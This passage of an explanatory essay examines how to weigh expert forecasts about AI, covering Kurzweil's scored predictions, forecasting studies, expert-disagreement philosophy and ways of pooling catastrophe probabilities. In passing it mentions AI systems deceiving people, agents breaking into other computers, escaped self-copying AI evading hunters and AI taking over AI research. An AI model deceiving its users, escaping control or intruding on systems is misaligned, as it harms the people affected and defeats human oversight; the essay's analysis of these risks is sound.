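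Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) makes predictions for 2009 and 2019 that are detailed enough for other people to check. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, a success rate of 94 percent. But IEEE Spectrum points out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his forecasts, and that one of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

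Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, instead asked outsiders to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how he split the predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark as many as they had time for on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer worked through the list in a different random order, so that those who stopped early did not all mark the same statements. The volunteers judged the predictions roughly half right and half wrong.

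For 2019 he had 105 predictions and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments between them, or about 29 per prediction. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) calls the results considerably worse than those for 2009. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares:

| Assessment | Share of the 2019 predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
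| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

One set of predictions for 2009 has been scored as 94 percent right and as about half right. A discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests several reasons for the difference. Kurzweil divided the text into 108 pieces, and Armstrong divided it into 172. If a sentence makes three claims and two come true, a marker who splits it up records two successes and one failure, while a marker who judges the sentence as a whole records one failure. The wording is also ambiguous, since a statement that computers "are" a certain way in 2009 could mean all of them, most of them or at least one.

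Some predictions are so vague that they have almost no content. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* quotes one about learning becoming a growing part of most people's employment, and a reader asked what Kurzweil was talking about. Vague wording doesn't always help the forecaster, because a strict assessor will call such a prediction false even if a generous one calls it true. Someone who misunderstands the prediction will probably call it false too, since most specific statements about the future are false.

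The 52 percent also overstates the number of separate mistakes. Kurzweil expected virtual reality to be everywhere by 2019, with three-dimensional callers who seem to be in the room and fully convincing artificial touch. That one wrong belief made a whole group of predictions fail.

A forecast can also be wrong mainly about timing. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers. That was an exaggeration in 2019, but such relationships are commonly reported in 2026. Although he was wrong on a strict reading, someone who had planned for his forecast would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it.

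I would trust the volunteers' marks more than Kurzweil's own, although the volunteers were self-selected and came from online forums where people had strong opinions about him. The drop in marks between the two dates is the best-supported finding, because the same organiser used much the same scale on the same book. Kurzweil clearly found it harder to predict twenty years ahead than ten.

Neither set of marks measures skill very well. Predicting that computers will get faster counts as much as predicting something nobody else expected. Kurzweil also didn't attach probabilities to his predictions. If he had given each prediction for 2019 a 25 percent chance, a result of 24 percent true or weakly true would have been excellent.

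### Larger studies of forecasting

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of expert forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, for instance that a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the expert gave a probability for each.

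On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Experts who explained the world through one big idea did worse than those who combined many smaller ones.

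Tetlock's findings are strong evidence against taking an expert's certainty at face value. They are weaker evidence about AI, since he asked mostly about politics and economics, and usually only a few years ahead. He also found that extending a line on a graph predicted better than experts did over short periods and for things that people can measure, which is evidence against Brown and Duguid's distrust of people who forecast this way.

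In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala collected and classified past predictions about AI. They separated predicted dates for AI's arrival from other claims, such as plans for building it and conditional predictions. One of their conditional examples is that if people build a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. Nobody can test that until someone builds such an AI. Joy's claim that a robot species is a small step from an intelligent robot is also conditional, so it remains untested too.

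Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became known for two findings. The first was that predictors tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Vinge had named specific years in his own forecast because a colleague had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making similar promises for thirty years. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this second finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The correction removes one of the main sources for the claim that AI experts forecast no better than amateurs, but it doesn't show that the experts forecast well.

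Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases in detail, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Kurzweil's book. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that predictions of every type should be stated with more uncertainty.

Two reviews cover whether anyone can accurately forecast ten or more years ahead. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for good studies of such forecasts and found very few. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to score for accuracy, and hardly any included probabilities. He concluded that the historical evidence leaves the question largely open, so his review doesn't show that experts can't make such forecasts.

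In 2022 his colleague Holden Karnofsky reported on a study he had commissioned from Arb Research, which scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions that were clearly right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a third of Heinlein's. Karnofsky thought this record was fine. It is better than one might expect from novelists looking decades ahead, but, as with Kurzweil's scores, the percentages depend on how easy the predictions were.

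### Recent forecasts about AI

The newest results concern numerical forecasts on clearly defined questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that came due by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The most striking case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

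The forecasters also underestimated AI progress on several other tests. That matters more than a single surprise, since events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 tries. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on these tests, contrary to the usual view that generalists with good habits beat specialists. These results don't settle which group's extinction forecasts were closer, because a person can underestimate how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that people will keep control of it.

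The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 its forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, though most of their less numerical predictions had held up. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 30 months away would take about 46 months. Like Kurzweil, the forecasters graded themselves, but they published numbers that others could check and reported an unfavorable result.

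Careful forecasters in 2022 expected slower progress than occurred, while well-informed enthusiasts in 2025 expected faster progress than occurred. These results don't show that the truth always lies halfway between sceptics and enthusiasts, because the first group made its forecasts before ChatGPT was released.

### Are machines easier to predict than society?

If Brown and Duguid are right about tunnel vision, people forecast machines better than they forecast what society does with them. A 2002 study by Richard Albright partly supports this. He reviewed 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Judges found that about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications had come true by the end of the century, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Computing was therefore unusually predictable among technologies, but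 this result doesn't measure how well people forecast social change.

Several people in this debate made forecasts of both kinds, so it is possible to compare them.

| Forecaster | Forecast about technology | Outcome | Forecast about society | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer (1940) | Uranium-235 supplies power | Right, though in large plants and not in homes or cars | Cities, classes and nations disappear | Wrong |
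| Farmer and Belin (1990) | Scientists can read the human genome by 2000 | Close | Genetic engineering to remove inherited diseases causes little controversy | Mixed |
| Vinge (1993) | People can create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Missed | Truly productive work belongs to an ever smaller elite | Not so far |
| Kurzweil (1999) | An affordable computer matches the brain by 2019 | Missed | People start relationships with automated companions by 2019 | A few years early |
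| Brown and Duguid (2001) | Conversation and common sense stay beyond machines for a long time | Partly overtaken | Cities, books and nation-states survive digital technology | Right so far |

Farmer and Belin's mixed result shows how hard it is to score social forecasts. Regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023 with little protest, but there was a worldwide outcry in 2018 when a scientist in China announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Both were genetic engineering of humans for health, so the score depends on which case the scorer considers.

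Judgments about social forecasts can also change. Brown and Duguid were right in 2001 that the internet had not sent office workers home. The pandemic sent them home in 2020, and many continued to work there, although most remained employees rather than becoming the independent entrepreneurs that had been forecast.

The technological forecasts in the table did no better overall than the social ones, but five pairs are far too few to tell whether one kind is generally more accurate. It would take nearly 400 forecasts of each kind, all dated and clearly worded, to reliably distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 40 percent one. Nobody has put together such a collection of social forecasts about machines. The evidence does support the narrower claim that people have predicted computing power better than they have predicted what computers would be able to do with it.

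Another problem with forecasts that machines will displace humanity is that people can only ever score the ones that fail. Anyone alive to review them will find that every such forecast whose date has passed was wrong, whether the danger was negligible all along or humanity was lucky.

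## How to weigh a confident forecast when experts disagree

Old forecasts show that experts are often too sure of themselves, but not which of today's experts is right about 2100. Anyone who wants an opinion now has to judge people who know far more than they do and who contradict one another. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, such as a juror listening to two scientists, can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without becoming an expert too.

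### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give, including their answers to each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, which degrees and posts partly show
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because a novice can't check most of what an expert says. Goldman calls such statements "esoteric", and calls those a novice can check "exoteric". In the dispute over evolvable AI, the question of whether developers could detect a hidden trait in a model is esoteric. Whether chess computers are a fair comparison is closer to an exoteric question, because anyone can see that a chess program only plays chess.

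A novice can also judge experts by how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that the speaker has practised, like a well-coached witness.

Degrees and academic posts show that established experts approve of someone's methods. They help a reader judge whether Eörs Szathmáry understands evolution, but they are less help in judging whether someone can forecast the displacement of humanity, because no university gives a degree in that.

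Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can assess it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, people can tell that she has special knowledge even if they don't have it themselves. She can also vouch for the students she trains.

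This works for astronomers because eclipses recur, so their predictions can be checked repeatedly. A forecaster's record of predicting the next year's AI models is good evidence of how well they will predict the following year's. It is much weaker evidence of how well they can predict 2100, because nobody has a record of predicting when one kind of being will displace another. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that Goldman had good reasons for judging the experts instead of the issue, but doubts that a novice can reliably reach a better-justified judgement this way.

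### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters whose instincts were remarkably good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for certain signs to reliably indicate certain outcomes, and if the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

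Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers don't meet the conditions, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same group as stock-picking. In their example, the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could say how.

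Forecasts about machines and humanity several decades ahead meet neither condition. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appealed to the converging "intuition" of Hendrycks and their own team. Szathmáry has studied major evolutionary transitions for decades, but he has never had the chance to predict one and find out whether he was right. By this standard, the shared intuition deserves little weight beyond the arguments behind it. The same goes for Boudry's expectation that defenders would hold escaped AI systems in check.

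An expert's confidence isn't much help either. Kahneman and Klein report that people feel sure when their information fits together well, even if it is poor. They also describe "fractionated expertise", which means being skilled at some tasks in a job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher whose forecasts about the next model are often right could easily feel just as sure of forecasts about the next fifty years.

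Feedback can also mislead forecasters. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Warnings about AI could have the opposite problem because, as Brown and Duguid observed, a warning that prevents the harm it predicts can look mistaken.

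Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on conditions. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more pessimistic and argues that experts are subject to nearly all the same biases as novices.

However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and some long-range forecasts don't rest on it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2130 because they have a well-tested theory of how the Moon moves, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.

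### Whose expertise?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the debate about superintelligent machines relies too much on machine learning experts and should also draw on what biologists and psychologists know about what it means to have goals. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes benefit because they spread if the deception works. A language model in use doesn't benefit in this way, he says, because deceiving people doesn't help it spread. He therefore thinks that many AI experts project the drives of evolved animals onto machines.

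The best reply comes from the AI Futures Project, and Boudry quotes it himself. Its forecasters point out that people inside AI companies talk about AI systems' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whatever they believe about its inner life. If assuming that an agent wants to finish a task helps a security team predict that it will break into another computer, the team should make that assumption.

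The reply works for behaviour within a task, but it doesn't show that the agent has a lasting drive to survive, which is Boudry's main point. One of his readers answers that the tasks keep getting longer and expects that agents will soon have coherent goals over long periods, a prediction researchers will be able to check.

Boudry's appeal to biology also supports his side less than it may seem to, because Müller and Szathmáry are biologists and are more worried than he is. It is better to split the question into parts and ask who has had useful feedback on each.

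| Question | Most relevant field | How soon people in the field learn that they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next AI models be able to do? | Machine learning | Months |
| Will a population of copying programs evolve, and in what direction? | Evolutionary biology | Days to years, in experiments |
| Would escaped copies survive the people hunting them? | Computer security | Hours to months |
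| How likely is an event, given what specialists know? | Forecasting | Usually a year or two |
| Will machines displace humans by 2100? | No single field | Nobody has had any feedback yet |

A computer worm specialist's view on the third question deserves a lot of weight, even if she has never thought about evolution. Her view on the last question deserves much less, because the answer depends on the answers to all the others.

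### How much should one more expert change your mind?

Suppose a reader starts by giving some disaster a 5 percent chance. An expert called Ruth then predicts it. From her past work, the reader thinks that Ruth predicts 60 percent of the disasters that happen, but also 20 percent of those that don't. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the forecast if the event will happen ÷ chance of the forecast if it won't)

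The old odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The forecast multiplies them by 60 ÷ 20 = 3, which gives 3 to 19, or a chance of about 14 percent.

| What the reader knows | Cases with a disaster | Cases without one | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from experts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Ruth predicts it | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Omar, who is as good as Ruth and works independently, predicts it too | 18 | 38 | 32% |
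| Omar only repeats Ruth | 30 | 190 | 14% |

Independence makes the difference between the last two rows, as Goldman proves with the same kind of calculation. He calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are as likely to follow another expert when that expert is wrong as when they are right. A guru's slavish followers are the extreme case because they always agree. But even if Omar follows Ruth only 40 percent of the time, his agreement adds no evidence unless he agrees more often when she is right.

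Someone who critically studies another expert's argument can add a little evidence. If Omar endorses Ruth's forecast 90 percent of the time when she is right and 80 percent of the time when she is wrong, his support raises the chance that she is right from 14 to 15 percent.

Agreement between experts on machines is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Joy took much of his argument from Moravec, so a reader persuaded by Moravec shouldn't count Joy as independent support. Müller and colleagues relied on Hendrycks's argument about testing and then counted his agreement as support, which has the same weakness. On the other side, Boudry says he found Drexler's essay about AI and evolution only recently, after reaching many of the same conclusions. If so, Drexler's agreement adds more support than agreement from someone who learned the argument from Boudry.

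The starting figure matters just as much. Ruth's forecast raises a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 percent to only 0.3 percent, but it raises an estimate of 25 percent to 50 percent. No one can measure the 60 and 20 percent for events like human extinction, so the example shows how to reason but doesn't supply a real estimate.

### Fame and incentives

Goldman distinguishes real experts from "reputational" ones, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are. Fame can be a sign of good work, but journalists and publishers also like striking claims, so a forecaster may be famous for making many of them. Suppose a reader thinks a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening, and an expert predicts it. If she predicts 95 percent of the disasters that happen and 90 percent of those that don't, her forecast would raise the reader's estimate only to 5.3 percent, however well known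 she is.

To show the effect of interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for studies funded by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies chose to study their more promising drugs.

Incentives in AI are harder to interpret. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of about 10 to 25 percent for an AI catastrophe, yet continue to build the technology. Warning that its own product may be catastrophic seems to go against a company's interest, which would make the warning more believable, but it also signals to investors that the product is powerful and may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The executives may be continuing because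 they don't fully believe their own figures, or because each expects somebody else to build the technology anyway.

Money and reputation can also affect a whole field. Goldman points out that researchers may exaggerate their findings to outsiders because they are competing for funds. Safety researchers attract more funding if people think AI is dangerous, and companies sell more if people think it is safe. When both sides have an interest, readers learn little from that fact unless one side's interest is clearly stronger. An interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

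### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have mostly studied a slightly different case, in which someone who already has an opinion meets an equally good judge who disagrees. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes two kinds of adviser. A guru is someone you defer to completely, roughly by believing what they would believe if they also had your information. A peer is someone you consider as likely as yourself to be right. Elga argues for the "equal weight view", that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

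He argues that the alternative leads to an absurd result. If you and a peer disagreed about a hundred questions, and each time you decided that you were probably right, you would end up believing that you are the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements.

David Christensen, who takes a similar view, uses the example of two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other's answer by pointing to their own calculation, because the calculation is what they disagree about.

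Splitting the difference sometimes seems wrong. If the friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, it seems reasonable to keep your own answer. Bogardus defends the equal weight view in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, but he finds Christensen and Elga's attempts to explain away such cases unsatisfactory. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises the further difficulty that able philosophers disagree about the view, so anyone who believes it should become less confident in it.

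In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view ignores whether anyone has read the evidence correctly. On that view, two people who have both misread it could make their beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

The three philosophers would give Boudry and Hendrycks different advice. Elga would tell both to move their views closer together if they regard each other as peers. But he accepts that people in complicated disputes often don't, because they disagree about so many related questions, and that may well be true here. Christensen would tell Hendrycks to judge Boudry's reliability by things that don't depend on who is right about selection, such as how well he knows the biology. Kelly would tell both to re-examine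 the evidence, and whoever had assessed it better would have less reason to change his view.

A novice is more like someone with two gurus who contradict each other than like a peer of either man, and has no worked-out opinion to split. Elga's and Christensen's reasoning suggests a position somewhere between the two, unless the novice has a reason from outside the dispute to trust one more. Kelly's advice is harder for a novice to follow, but it is useful for the exoteric steps. A novice who can see that a comparison is bad doesn't have to give it half the weight just because a professor made it.

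### Combining 0.1 percent and 25 percent

There is more than one way to find the middle between two experts' forecasts, such as a 0.1 percent and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project were about that far apart.

The ordinary average of the two forecasts is (0.1 + 25) ÷ 2 = 12.55, or about 12.6 percent. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 999 and the concerned expert's are 1 to 3, so the mean is 1 to √(999 × 3), or about 1 to 55, which is a chance of 1.8 percent. The first result is about seven times the second, although both methods use the same forecasts.

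Averaging makes sense if the reader thinks that one of the experts has the right picture of the world and that each is equally likely to be the one. There is then a 50 percent chance that the risk is 25 percent, which alone adds 12.5 percentage points to the average. But the average barely reflects how confident the sceptic is. If he had put the risk at one in a million, the average would still be about 12.5 percent.

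The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. If the sceptic's estimate is one in a million, the mean falls to about 0.06 percent, and if his estimate is zero, the mean is zero whatever the others estimate. Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He gives a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole range of possibilities.

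In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends logarithmic pooling, a geometric method, for experts who have assessed the same evidence. He notes that it has a property called external Bayesianity, which usually means that the result is the same whether the experts pool their opinions before or after updating on new evidence. If new evidence triples the odds, for example, logarithmic pooling gives 5.2 percent in either order, while averaging gives 30 percent if the experts pool first and 25 percent if they update first.

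That is a good mathematical reason to prefer the geometric method, but it doesn't show that the risk is 1.8 percent. A reader who sees only a combined figure should find out which method produced it and how far apart the original answers were.

### What a single number hides

A very low figure may look more certain than it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a sceptic calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. If there is a 1 percent chance that his argument contains a mistake, and the risk would then be 1 percent, the total is:

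0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = about 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, a hundred times the sceptic's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a 90 percent chance of disaster but has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 1 percent if the argument is unsound. The overall risk then falls to about 46 percent.

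How an expert divides up an argument can also change the result. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises, and its author's overall estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2070 was above 10 percent. The report warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total. Someone who gives every premise 80 percent gets 51 percent from three premises and 26 percent from six. But using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. The report also notes that its figure is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover.

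Lohn mainly objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- You have firm evidence for one star in six sides, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6.
- Only two sides rule a star out, so its "plausibility" is 4/6.
- If you had to guess the probability from the sides you have seen, you would say 1/3.

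For AI, he suggests splitting an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The probability of a catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25 percent might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which leaves no room for ignorance, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means she thinks she knows almost nothing.

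Two experts could therefore see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities, if they disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. A sceptic who assigns 0.0005 to evidence for, 0.4995 to evidence against and 0.5 to uncertainty gets a probability of 0.1 percent. A concerned expert who assigns 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 gets 25 percent. Lohn accepts that his method also tries to measure the unknowable, and that different rules for combining experts' judgements can produce strange results. But policymakers can easily follow his advice to ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how probable the outcome is.

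### From belief to action

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree about what to do, because the decision also depends on the downsides of the precautions. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a precaution would halve its probability. The precaution is worth taking if its downsides amount to less than 500 units times the probability of the disaster without it.

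| Probability of disaster | Benefit of the measure | Worth it at a cost of 1? | Worth it at a cost of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | No | No |
| 1.8% | 9 | Yes | No |
| 12.6% | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | 125 | Yes | Yes |

The choice between the two ways of combining experts doesn't affect the cheap measure, but it decides whether the expensive one is worthwhile. (The example assumes that people can put a finite figure on the harm, which many would dispute for extinction.)

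In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle rather than a calculation like this. They take the principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which calls for "cost-effective measures". They add that because society could collapse, people should address the risk "according to the worst possible outcomes" within the range of expert opinion.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the dangers of a new technology but not the dangers of doing without it. In his view, fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, left many children blind or stunted. He also cites governments that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots.

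These are fair criticisms of a strict precautionary principle, but the Rio text is milder. It covers only cost-effective measures, which rules out any that do more harm than good. The sentence Müller and colleagues added is more open to his objection. If only the worst outcome counts, the expert with the most extreme opinion sets the policy. A ban could also have terrible outcomes, for example by leaving the technology to the least careful developers, and the rule gives no way to choose between two worst cases.

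The best reply to Boudry is that people could correct the mistakes in his examples, for instance by restarting reactors, but nobody can undo an extinction. Boudry largely accepts this, and mentions that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a long-standing critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks. The ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which both sides support, would place little burden on honest developers, so it is like the cheap measure in the table. Stopping AI development altogether would be much more like the expensive one.

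### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of extinction from AI are guesses that look like measurements. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- From similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
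- From a reliable theory, which people have for asteroid impacts, together with records of thousands of small ones. But no such theory exists for AI.
- From personal judgement, which the forecaster's past accuracy might support. But accuracy on ordinary questions shows little about very rare events.

They support the last point with a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

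Those numbers depend on the spread, however. If both forecasters answered 1,000 questions about one-in-a-million events, the cautious one would expect about ten of the events to happen. Almost certainly none would, so the exaggeration would show quickly. A tournament of rare events could therefore test forecasters better than the thought experiment suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor could still answer that skill at judging other rare events may not help with AI.

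They also think the published figures are probably too high, because forecasters, like AI researchers, are self-selected, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring also pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover their score, so guessing high is safer. They conclude that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to them.

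*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers the most practical reply, which is that people can't avoid using rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is an option, because deciding to do nothing also rests on a view of the risk. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986, although they had no large statistical trials to rely on. The argument seems right, but those engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, and nobody has comparable evidence about extinction.

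Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about a version of Pascal's wager, in which a huge enough harm justifies any precaution, however unlikely the harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This doesn't help much against Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject those probabilities.

A reader of their essay raised a better objection, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They anticipate this objection, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for democratic government, but people who might die in an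 accident have not consented to the risk either.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. It treats the dangers of advanced AI as Knightian uncertainty, in which people have no sound way to assign probabilities. But it argues that governments therefore have to consider unprecedented scenarios. For example, a government can ask what it would do if a self-copying program spread through its hospitals without first agreeing on how likely that is.

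Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Such policies are a good place to start when experts disagree this much. They are less helpful if the only measures that would prevent a disaster are expensive, because someone then has to decide whether the risk is large enough to justify them, which requires at least a rough probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be useful to governments because people can check them.

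### Questions to put to any forecast

These questions apply to reassuring forecasts as much as to alarming ones:

- What exactly is supposed to happen, or not happen, and by what date?
- Has the forecaster made similar predictions that people could check, and how did they turn out?
- Which step in the argument is the weakest, and what would the forecaster expect if it failed?
- Did the experts who agree reach their conclusion separately, or did they get it from one another?
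- What does the forecaster stand to gain if people believe the forecast?
- How strong is the evidence for the outcome, how strong is the evidence against it, and how much is missing?
- If the forecast turns out to be wrong, what will probably have been the reason? (Klein asks project teams a similar question before they start, because people find more faults in a plan once they imagine that it has already failed.)
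- Would a probability ten times higher or lower change what anyone should do now?
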